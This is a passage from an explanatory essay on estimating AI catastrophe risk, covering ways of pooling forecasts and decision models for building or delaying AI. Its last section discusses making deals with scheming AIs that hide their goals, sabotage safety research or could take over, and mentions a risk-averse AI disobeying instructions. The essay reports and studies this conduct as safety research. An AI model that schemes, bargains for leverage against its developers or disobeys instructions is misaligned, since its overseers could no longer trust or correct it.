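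Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to go a certain way. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply the probabilities of the steps. But each step must be one that the outcome actually requires. He doubted that this was true of Soares's chain of steps to survival, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or mediocre researchers might solve the problem if it is easy.

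He accepted part of the objection, though. If AI had already done $1 trillion of damage, a lot else would probably have gone wrong too, so he was considering a higher probability for the step from there to total disempowerment. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double his result to about 10%.

Forecasters can check their estimates for consistency by working out one chain of steps to catastrophe and another to survival. Someone who found Carlsmith's steps and Soares's survival steps equally reasonable would put the catastrophe Carlsmith describes at 5% and survival at 22.5%. Other kinds of catastrophe could account for some of the remaining 72.5%, but hardly all of it, so she would have to revise at least one of the chains.

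### Routes that the list leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities of the listed steps covers only the futures in which every step happens, so Carlsmith called his 5% a lower bound. For example, scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, even if there were no strong incentive to build them. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and he doubted that they made up close to half the risk of a takeover.

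A reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Its author multiplied the chances that each of five things fails to save humanity. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents and, if somebody does, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe. If training fails, he gave a 70% chance that better methods work. If those fail too, he gave a 60% chance that people shut AI down after some near misses and, if they don't, a 20% chance that AI couldn't defeat humanity anyway. Multiplying the chances of failure gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

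Harms accuses the reviewer of the multiple stage fallacy. The reviewer had anticipated this objection, saying he explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier protections had failed. Harms answers that stating the assumption isn't enough. The figures partly support Harms, because the reviewer gives better methods the same 70% chance as ordinary training, although people would need them only if the problem had turned out to be hard. Researchers might be trying much harder by then, so 70% isn't absurd. But lowering it to 50%, and the chance of a shutdown to 40%, would raise the total to 6.5%.

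Harms also lists routes that the five stages miss. People might use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, which the reviewer had counted separately. One rogue system might do enormous harm even if nearly all the others were safe. Humans might gradually lose influence as they hand AI more and more decisions to keep up with competitors. There will also be dangers that nobody has thought of.

Adding routes to catastrophe has its own risk, which *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes as the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster who thinks of ten routes, and gives each a 5% chance because anything lower feels overconfident, ends up at 40% if the ten are independent. A worried person can make almost any event look probable by adding alternatives, just as a critic can make it look improbable by adding requirements. Neither list is worth much until someone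 has checked that the requirements are necessary and the alternatives are distinct.

### Three ways to combine forecasts

Organizers who collect many people's figures usually want to publish one number. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The median is 5%, and the mean is about 23.2%.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The organizer first turns each probability *p* into odds by dividing it by 1 − *p*.

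| Probability | Odds | Odds as a number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 0.00010001 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.010101 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 0.052632 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 |

She then multiplies the five odds together, which gives about 0.00000012, and takes the fifth root, which is 0.0413. She converts these pooled odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, which gives 0.0413 / 1.0413, or about 4.0%.

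The same five people can therefore appear in a headline as 4%, 5% or 23%. Changing one answer at a time shows why.

| Change | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 23.2% | 4.0% |
| The 90% becomes 99% | 5% | 25.0% | 6.2% |
| The 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | 5% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| The person at 90% drops out | 3% | 6.5% | 1.1% |

The person at 90% contributes 18 of the mean's 23.2 percentage points. Nobody can offset her answer by being equally confident that there won't be a catastrophe, because a probability can't go below zero. A skeptic who moves from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million cuts the estimate a hundredfold but hardly changes the mean. The geometric mean of odds responds to extreme answers at both ends, but if anyone answers exactly 0%, it is zero whatever the others answer. The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, which helps if they are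 typing errors but discards useful information if the people who gave them know something the others don't.

The mean makes sense when one of the forecasters is probably right and nobody knows which. Suppose one engineer says a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing today and another says one in a trillion. The geometric mean of odds is one in a million, which makes the bridge seem safe to cross. The mean is 25%, and anyone who thinks the first engineer might be the competent one should not cross it. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the mean for two experts who say 1% and 10%, when the person asking has no idea which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

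The geometric mean of odds is better suited to forecasters who have all considered the evidence carefully and differ in how strong they think it is. If everyone learns something that doubles their odds, the pooled odds double too. In the example with five forecasters, the odds implied by the mean probability would rise by only about 28%. However, news usually also shows which forecasters expected it. A sensible organizer would then give those forecasters more weight, which no fixed formula does.

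On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score of the three methods, at 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores more than switching between any of the three methods did. This is modest evidence for using the geometric mean of odds on ordinary questions, but not for using it on very rare events.

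### Whether the forecasters know the same things

All three methods give a result within the range of the answers, but the right result sometimes lies outside it. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), by Neyman and Roughgarden, explains this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. An expert who has seen no flips should give the next flip a 1/2 chance of landing heads, and an expert who has seen one flip land heads should say 2/3. Suppose two experts have each seen one flip, and both say 2/3. If they saw the same flip, 2/3 is right, but if they saw different flips, there have been two heads and the right answer is 3/4.

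Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), concludes that averaging works when forecasters have much the same evidence. When their evidence is separate, the organizer should do something closer to adding the evidence up, by moving the pooled figure further from where everyone started. Forecasting researchers call this extremizing and often do it by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1.

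How much to extremize depends on how much information the forecasters share. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) recommends extremizing a lot when forecasters have very different sources, and only a little when they are close collaborators. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs almost no extremizing, because the members have already shared what they know. The participants in the 2022 tournament had spent months reading one another's arguments, so there is little reason to extremize their figures.

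Another problem, specific to AI catastrophe, is that there is no agreed starting probability. Raising the odds to a power of 1.5 moves the estimate away from 50%, which would cut the five forecasters' 4.0% to 0.8%. But suppose they all started at 0.1%, because technologies almost never wipe out a species, and arguments about AI then raised their pooled estimate to 4%. If their evidence was separate, the organizer should raise the figure further. The pooled odds are 41 times the starting odds. Raising 41 to the power of 1.5 gives about 265, and 265 times the starting odds corresponds to a probability of 21%. The same correction can therefore reduce the estimate to a fifth or increase it fivefold, depending on what the forecasters would have believed before they heard any arguments.

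No pooling method removes an error that a question's wording introduces into everyone's estimates. Extremizing can make the error worse, because it treats agreement caused by the wording as if it came from evidence.

### The spread in the tournament

The medians from the 2022 tournament, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, conceal wide disagreement within each group. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question about AI causing extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. At least a tenth of them gave figures below 1 in 5 million. The estimates of all but two of the 29 AI experts were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

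Estimates for 2030 varied even more, and the AI experts' answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude. Forecasters also tended to disagree more about AI than about nuclear war or natural disasters. The 15 specialists in existential risk in general gave much closer estimates for AI by 2100, within a factor of 10 to 100, but the group was small and its members may have relied on the same sources.

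The factor of 100 billion overstates the disagreement for most purposes. The difference between 0.1% and 20% matters much more than the difference between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a trillion. Two people who gave those last two figures would both think the danger is negligible, and neither could explain what evidence separates their figures.

But tiny numbers do affect the geometric mean. If the most skeptical of the five forecasters had written 0%, an organizer would have to replace it with a positive number, and the pooled figure would depend on which number she chose. It would be 1.6% with one in a million and 0.026% with one in a quadrillion.

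### Two camps and one number

A pooled figure is most misleading when forecasters fall into separate groups. In the 2023 debate between skeptics and people worried about AI, the two sides ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%. The mean of the two is about 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. Neither figure matches what a typical member of either group believed.

The order of the arithmetic also matters. Averaging Carlsmith's and Soares's answers at each of the three steps gives 75%, 65% and 57.5%, which multiply to 28%. Averaging their final figures gives 41%. The first method combines one man's answer at one step with the other's at the next, so it treats being right about whether safe AI is hard to build as unrelated to being right about whether unsafe AI would win. If the aim is to allow for the chance that either of them is right, the organizer should multiply each man's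 answers separately and then pool the two results.

Averaging annual risk estimates and then projecting the average over decades can give a very different result from projecting each estimate first and then averaging. Suppose half of a planner's advisers put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% a year and the other half put it at 10% a year. The mean is about 5% a year, which implies a 7.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe for the next fifty years. The first group's estimate implies a 95% chance, and the second group's implies 0.5%. If the planner thinks each group is equally likely to be right, the chance is the average of those two, or 48%.

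Knowing about the two camps would also help her learn more from events. Suppose ten years pass without a catastrophe. The first camp gave that a 99% chance and the second only 35%, so she should now be about 74% confident in the first camp, and her estimate for the eleventh year should fall to 2.7%. A planner who knew only the pooled 5% would have no obvious reason to revise it.

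## How a probability changes a decision

A government needs more than a probability of AI catastrophe to decide what to do. It also needs to know how good success would be, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how much safer AI would become if the government waited.

### Build, delay or abstain

Suppose a world without advanced AI is worth 0, a world where AI goes well is worth *G*, and a catastrophe is worth −*L*. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if people build advanced AI now. The expected value of building now is:

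(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L* = *G* − *p*(*G* + *L*)

Building now is better than never building if this is above zero, which means that *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). The two options are equally good when *p* equals that value, the break-even probability. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good (*L* = 9*G*), the break-even probability is 10%.

The government could also delay, pay for safety research and then build. Suppose the delay lowers the risk by a fraction *r* but has downsides worth *c*, such as new medicines arriving later. The expected value of delaying is *G* − (1 − *r*)*p*(*G* + *L*) − *c*. Delaying is therefore better than building now if *r* × *p* × (*G* + *L*) is greater than *c*.

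If the delay cuts the risk by a tenth and loses 2% of the gain (*r* = 10% and *c* = 0.02*G*), it is better than building now when *p* is above 2%, and better than never building when *p* is below about 10.9%. The table applies these values to three published figures.

| *p* | Build now | Delay, then build | Never build | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.96*G* | 0.95*G* | 0 | Build now |
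| 5% | 0.50*G* | 0.53*G* | 0 | Delay |
| 25% | −1.50*G* | −1.27*G* | 0 | Never build |

The figures are the medians from superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, AI researchers in the 2023 survey and leaders in AI safety at a 2026 meeting. A government that took them at face value would take one of three different actions, depending on which group it asked. But if its estimate tripled from 3% to 9%, it would still choose delay, which is the best option at both probabilities.

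The government should not use these three estimates as *p* without adjusting them, because they refer to different events and dates. Only the 0.38% is limited to extinction, the 5% has no deadline, and the 25% includes causes other than AI. All three also allow for efforts to reduce the danger, whereas *p* is the risk if people build now.

### What moves the thresholds

Whether delay is the best option depends on how much it reduces the risk as well as on the level of risk. If a delay of the same cost halved the risk, it would be best for any *p* between 0.4% and 19.6%. If it cut the risk by only 1%, it would never be best, because any risk high enough to make waiting better than building now would make never building better still. Delay can be best at some level of risk only if *r* is greater than *c*/*G*, which is 2% here.

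The values of *G* and *L* can matter more than *p*. The next table keeps the original delay and changes only how bad a catastrophe is.

| Loss from catastrophe | Build now | Delay | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = *G* | below 10% | 10% to 54% | above 54% |
| *L* = 9*G* | below 2% | 2% to 10.9% | above 10.9% |
| *L* = 99*G* | below 0.2% | 0.2% to 1.1% | above 1.1% |

If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, an official who thinks a catastrophe would be as bad as success would be good should build the AI at once, but an official who thinks it would be 99 times as bad as that should never build it.

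A more precise estimate is useful only if it might fall on the other side of a threshold, and small errors near a threshold do little harm. If the true risk is 1% and the government delays, it loses only 0.01*G* compared with building now. If it builds because it believes the risk is 0.38%, and the true risk is 25%, it loses 1.5*G* compared with never building. The government should therefore care much more about whether the superforecasters or the safety leaders are closer to the truth than about whether the risk is 3% or 9%.

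The example allows only one delay. If the government could keep delaying on the same terms, it should do so until the risk fell to about 2%. With a starting risk of 25%, this policy would take 24 delays and have an expected value of about 0.32*G*, which is better than never building. In practice, later delays would probably reduce the risk by less, as researchers ran out of easy improvements.

### Growth against extinction

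Economists have built more detailed versions of this choice. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long society should run an AI that raises incomes by 10% a year but might kill everyone. He starts from the value Americans place on their own safety, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year.

With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, running the AI for a year is as bad for people as losing 6% of their consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they reach that point after 40 years, when incomes have risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With a 2% yearly risk, the loss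 is equivalent to 12% of consumption from the start, which is more than the gain, so society should never run the AI. Jones made up both risks to illustrate the point.

The result also changes if extra income loses its value faster. If each doubling of income adds only half as much to well-being as the one before, society should stop after 4.5 years, having taken a 4% risk. Well-being then has a ceiling. If death is 0 and today's average American is at 6, even infinite wealth would bring her only to 7.

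Jones also works out the largest one-time risk worth taking for AI that permanently speeds up growth from 2% to 10% a year.

| Each doubling of income adds | 10% growth | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About as much as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% follows from the break-even formula. If incomes would otherwise stay flat, infinite wealth would raise well-being from 6 to 7, so *G* is 1, *L* is 6 and the break-even risk is one in seven. But ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, which halves the break-even risk to 7.1%.

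The last column shows that the cautious result reverses if AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk would then rise from 4.9% to 29%, because the limit on the value of extra income doesn't apply to extra years of life. A reader who accepts Jones's other assumptions should therefore care more about whether AI will cure aging than about how rich it will make people.

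Jones leaves out the option of waiting while AI becomes safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds pauses to the model, along with growth from sources other than AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pauses. With the corrected code, a pause is best in some cases.

### How much to spend on safety

A government that expects AI to arrive regardless of what the government does can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with the value US agencies place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

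His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending could remove up to half of that risk, and a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 7.2% if a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk.

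Jones also ran ten million simulations in which the risk ranged from 0 to 2% and the other uncertain values varied. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how well such spending works, and Jones said in an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure.

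Under Jones's other main assumptions, spending is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 0.24%. The superforecasters' 0.38% would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, even though the same figure favored building immediately in the first example. But that figure covers the whole period to 2100, while Jones's risk arrives within ten years. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2050 was 0.03%, which is too low to justify any spending.

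### When to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep them as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it would therefore raise their life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone was below 97%.

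The same break-even formula applies here. The gain is 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so the break-even risk, *G*/(*G* + *L*), is 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives to only 60 years, the gain would be 20 years and the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

Bostrom then supposes that people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. While they wait, about 1 in 40 of them dies each year without reaching the longer life. The table gives the best delay for several starting risks.

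| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

These falls are proportional, so a fall of 10% a year takes a 20% risk to 18% after one year. In that column, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 18.6%. Waiting another year would then remove 1.9 percentage points of risk, but 1 in 40 people would lose an 81% chance of a very long life, a loss of about two points. The longest waits occur at intermediate rates of progress, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and the risk soon becomes small if it is very fast.

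Several assumptions can change these answers. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay is zero. If people value each year of life 3% less for every year they have to wait for it, the best delay is 29 years, because life centuries from now then counts for little. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay is zero again. Medical progress without superintelligence would allow a longer delay, since fewer people would die in the meantime.

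Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is once superintelligence exists but before its developers release it widely, because researchers could then study the real system. With a starting risk of 20%, the best length for a pause ranges from zero to 1.3 years across his eight scenarios. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers or to the military, or become permanent.

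The value of any delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what a regulator can promise without knowing this. The regulator wants to keep the risk of losing control of AI to about 1% a month, and to delay development by no more than a year so that a rival doesn't catch up. In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, and the final system would carry about 57 times the allowed risk without further protection.

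Safety research would have to halve that danger nearly six times. At the rate Gan assumes, this would take about 17 months even if the developer used all its computing power for safety research. The regulator has 30 months, so it cannot keep both promises unless research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

One plan is to do only safety research at first and then develop AI at the original pace. The developer's computing power quadruples each year, so if it starts development a year late, it can keep that pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half. If research is just productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, so the comparison illustrates how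 much a delay could reduce the risk and is not a forecast.

### Whose lives count

The results of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depend heavily on leaving out future generations. Bostrom said in a discussion of the paper that he would not argue that considering only existing people is correct. He had earlier reached very different conclusions when he counted future people too. The mathematician Olle Häggström recalls in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom wrote in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. This implies that extinction would mean the loss of at least 10 quadrillion lives, nearly all of them in the future.

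About 62 million people die each year. If a year's delay led to that many deaths but reduced the risk to 10 quadrillion lives, a reduction of less than a millionth of a percentage point would be enough to justify it. When only existing people were counted, the delay in the example above had to cut the risk by about two percentage points, roughly three million times as much.

Waiting also exposes humanity to other dangers, such as nuclear war. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these against the risk from AI. Humanity is most likely to survive if it waits roughly as long as each extra year reduces the risk from AI by more than the other dangers add. If those dangers amount to 0.1% a year, a delay that cuts the risk from AI by only a millionth of a percentage point is not worthwhile, even for future generations. Binder found that a risk of a few percent could be reasonable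 for humanity as a whole to take, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher one.

In Jones's growth model, counting future people more heavily can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls toward zero, because an almost endless future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because future people would live longer too. The second result is sensitive to the rates Jones chose, at which the value of the future shrinks by 0.05% a year with AI and 0.55% without it. Those rates make the future with AI worth about 11 times as much. At rates of 0.5% and 1%, the acceptable risk would be about 52%.

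Jones and Bostrom also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Jones points out that many people would consider the 10% chance of extinction much worse, because it could leave nobody to carry on. Someone who agrees should accept less risk than either model implies.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom ignores what people want and whether they have agreed to the gamble. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. Bostrom includes a version in which extra years gradually lose their value. But even in that version, with the setting he uses and no discounting, a person would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining life, which few people would do.

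Consent is a harder problem because people's interests differ. Jones finds that poor people have more to gain from faster growth, and Bostrom adds that old and sick people have less time to wait. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. That would protect people who have a lot to lose, but it could let healthy people block a gamble that dying people would choose to take.

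### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

If extinction would mean the loss of 10 quadrillion lives, a 1 in 100 trillion chance of preventing it is worth as much as saving 100 lives. A charity offering that chance would then be a better use of money than one certain to save 99 people. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could demand almost any sacrifice, however weak the evidence. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems worth handing over your wallet for. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists a 2021 interview with the writer Tom Chivers, who found the risk from AI plausible but felt as if he was in a Pascal's mugging.

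One reply is that the probabilities for AI aren't tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is higher than the chance of a house fire, about 1 in 300 (0.33%), and people buy insurance against that. This answers the objection for a government whose policy could cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, but it helps less for a donor whose gift might cut it by only one in a billion.

Another reply is that the case for reducing the risk doesn't need vast stakes. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. At $10 million a life, cutting every American's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about $3.4 trillion. They also argue that democratic governments can't base policy on the value of the far future, because doing so would justify extreme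 sacrifices by people alive today. Jones's spending estimate also gives no weight to future generations in its main case.

Very large stakes can also favor taking a risk. If well-being has no ceiling and AI could bring infinite wealth, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in Jones's model. He finds this unappealing, and a ceiling on well-being avoids that conclusion. One could similarly limit how bad any disaster can be, but then a billion more deaths would hardly matter in a disaster already near the limit, which is also hard to accept.

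A simpler rule is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million. But small risks add up. A company that took a thousand separate risks of one in two million could ignore each of them, even though the total risk would be about 1 in 2,000.

When an action has a very small effect on the risk, it is also hard to know whether the action helps at all. A campaign for a pause might cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or raise it by as much if it drove research into secret military programs. Multiplying that change by 10 quadrillion lives gives an enormous expected gain or loss, but doesn't help determine whether the campaign would lower or raise the risk.

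## When a deal with a misaligned AI is worth making

A misaligned AI could work against its developers or cooperate with them. At present it would gain little by being open about its goals, because its developers would retrain it or shut it down. Some researchers want to change this by paying such systems to reveal their misalignment and work honestly.

*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) focuses on AIs too weak to take over but capable enough to help prevent a takeover by later ones. A schemer is an AI that hides its real goals from its developers and pursues them when it can. In the paper's fictional example, a company in 2028 relies on a scheming AI for most of its software and much of its safety research. The AI never tries to take over, because it would probably fail. But nobody discovers that it is misaligned, its safety research is worse than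 it could be, and the company then builds a more capable AI that does take over.

Under a deal, the company would offer the first AI money or computing power to use for any harmless purpose. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop undermining safety research and report security flaws. The demonstration alone could be very valuable because, as one commenter on the proposal argued, developers who learned that a system they trusted had been working against them would probably be far more careful with the next one.

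An early schemer has good reason to accept a deal, since its developers will soon replace it with a more capable AI that may have different goals. Stastny and colleagues consider systems with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

### What each side would accept

To illustrate the possible gains, Stastny and colleagues give made-up probabilities for who ends up in control.

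| | Humans | The early AI | Later AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The early AI cooperates | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| The early AI sabotages | 50% | 1% | 49% |

Each side has a reservation price, which is the most it would give or the least it would accept in a deal. Suppose humans offer the AI a share of all the resources that will ever be available, which they can deliver only if they stay in control. Suppose also that both sides value resources linearly, so twice as much is twice as good, and that neither sees any value in a future that someone else controls. The AI thinks there is a 25% chance that humans would keep their promise.

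If the AI chooses sabotage, it expects to get 1% of the future. If it cooperates, its chance of payment is 0.9 × 0.25, or 22.5%. Cooperating for a promised share *s* is therefore better if 0.225 × *s* is more than 1%, so the AI will accept any share above about 4.4%.

Without a deal, humans expect to keep 50% of the future. With a deal that they honor, they expect 0.9 × (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share promised to the AI. This is more than 50% if *s* is below about 44%. Promising 10% would raise humans' expected share from 50% to 81% and the AI's from 1% to 2.25%. These gains come at the expense of later AIs, which don't exist yet and can't make a competing offer.

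Distrust increases the share of the future that humans must offer the AI, but it rarely prevents a deal. If the AI trusted humans completely, it would accept 1.1% of the future. If it thought they had a 25% chance of keeping their promise, it would want four times as much. If humans offered the full 44%, the AI would refuse only if it thought that chance was below 2.5%.

A lower estimate of takeover risk greatly narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. If humans would keep control in 85% of cases even after the early AI chose sabotage, and later AIs would take control in 14%, humans could offer at most 5.6% of the future. The AI would still require 4.4%, and the deal would fail if its trust fell below 20%. People who think takeover is likely therefore have more reason to offer a deal, provided that the AI's help would make a large difference. If cooperation raised the humans' chance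 of keeping control only from 50% to 55%, they could offer at most 9%, even though the risk of takeover would be very high.

The AI's beliefs matter as much as the humans'. If it thought sabotage gave it a 10% chance of control instead of 1%, it would want 44% of the future, which is the most humans could give up without being worse off than with no deal. An overconfident AI might therefore refuse a deal that would benefit it.

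The AI might also expect a later AI to share its goals. If it put the chance of this at 10%, it would want about 22% of the future. If it put the chance above 23%, no deal would be possible. One commenter thought shared goals fairly likely, because a training process that has produced certain goals once may do so again. Developers could make this less likely by varying the training data between generations, but another commenter warned that large changes would be expensive and might add risks of their own. An AI that cared only about its own experiences would not have this reason to demand more, since a selfish successor would do nothing for it.

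### An AI that might succeed

Humans would have to offer much more to an AI with a real chance of taking over. Suppose its chance is 50% and it is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a gamble at its expected value. Rebelling is then worth half of all resources to it, so humans would have to offer more than half even if it trusted them completely. If it thought there was a 51% chance that they would keep their word, they would have to offer more than 98%. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill point out that an AI with so many resources could soon seize the rest, and that it might not believe such a large offer.

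They propose training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, which means valuing each further unit less than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100. It could still have a strange goal, such as making paperclips, as long as extra resources mattered less and less to it. As an example, they use this formula for the utility of having *w* dollars, meaning how much the AI values it:

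*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

The AI's utility is 0 if it has nothing, 0.63 if it has $100 and 0.993 if it has $500. Even if it owned the whole universe, its utility could not exceed 1.

Suppose that a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing and a successful one gives it practically everything. If the chance of success is 50%, the expected utility of rebelling is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5. The AI could instead cooperate for a promised payment of *x* dollars, which it thinks there is a 51% chance of receiving. It will cooperate if

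0.51 × (1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

Dividing both sides by 0.51 and rearranging gives *e*^(−0.01*x*) < 1/51. Taking logarithms gives *x* > 100 × ln 51, or about $393.20, so an offer of $394 is enough.

In general, suppose the AI thinks it would be paid with probability *P* and that a rebellion would succeed with probability *Q*. The offer must then exceed 100 × ln(*P*/(*P* − *Q*)) dollars for this risk-averse AI, and a share *Q*/*P* of all resources for a risk-neutral one.

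| Chance of takeover | Chance of payment | Risk-averse AI wants | Risk-neutral AI wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | $22 | 20% of everything |
| 50% | 90% | $81 | 56% |
| 50% | 60% | $179 | 83% |
| 50% | 51% | $393 | 98% |
| 90% | 95% | $294 | 95% |
| 60% | 51% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

Either kind of AI will make a deal only if it thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed at a takeover. If so, a small payment is enough for the risk-averse AI unless the two probabilities are extremely close.

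The $394 is the present value of all future payments, which is about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future by 10% a year. Developers might have to pay every running copy of the AI, because a copy might not care what the others receive. Paying a million copies would still cost only about $100,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, in case developers have misjudged the AI's risk aversion or its trust in them. Higher pay might also be the ethical choice if AI systems have interests that matter morally.

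At these prices, the human estimate of takeover risk hardly affects the decision, so even someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely could support paying. Counting only American lives, at the $10 million each that Shulman and Thornley use, a $394 payment is worthwhile if it lowers the probability that everyone dies by about one in nine trillion. Paying a million copies $39,400 each is worthwhile if it lowers that probability by about a thousandth of a percentage point. This calculation leaves out the work of setting up a credible system for making the payments.

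### How much risk aversion is enough

An AI that is almost certain it could take over won't accept any payment, because humans can't make their promise to pay more certain than that. Forethought therefore wants developers to make deals sooner, with less powerful systems or with the same system earlier in training. An AI in training may suspect that an apparent chance to take over is only a test, which lowers its estimate of its chance of success.

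An AI can also be too risk-averse to cooperate. Suppose it could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. An AI with the risk aversion in the formula above would cooperate, but a much more risk-averse one would steal the $10. An AI ten thousand times less risk-averse than in the formula would require about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Developers could still afford that if the system's daily work were worth much more, so they don't need to hit an exact level of risk aversion.

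An outsider, such as a criminal or another misaligned AI, might try to hire the AI away from its developers. Offering more wouldn't help much, because the AI cares far more about the chance of payment than about the amount. If it thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay a promised $394 and an outsider is 50% likely to keep its promise, it will turn down the outsider even if the outsider offers the universe.

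That preference seems absurd to humans, and a clever AI might reason its way out of it. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the preference is consistent, so nobody could exploit it with a Dutch book. The usual argument that gambles become attractive when someone can take many of them also fails here, because an AI with this utility function that rejects each of several independent gambles will also reject them as a bundle.

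A more practical worry is that a very risk-averse AI would go to great lengths to avoid small chances of outcomes it considers terrible. If it cared only about human welfare, it might disobey an instruction that would almost certainly do a lot of good because following it carried a tiny risk of disaster. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against giving a risk-averse AI the goal of maximizing welfare without also training it to respect rules and instructions.

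### Whether training can produce it

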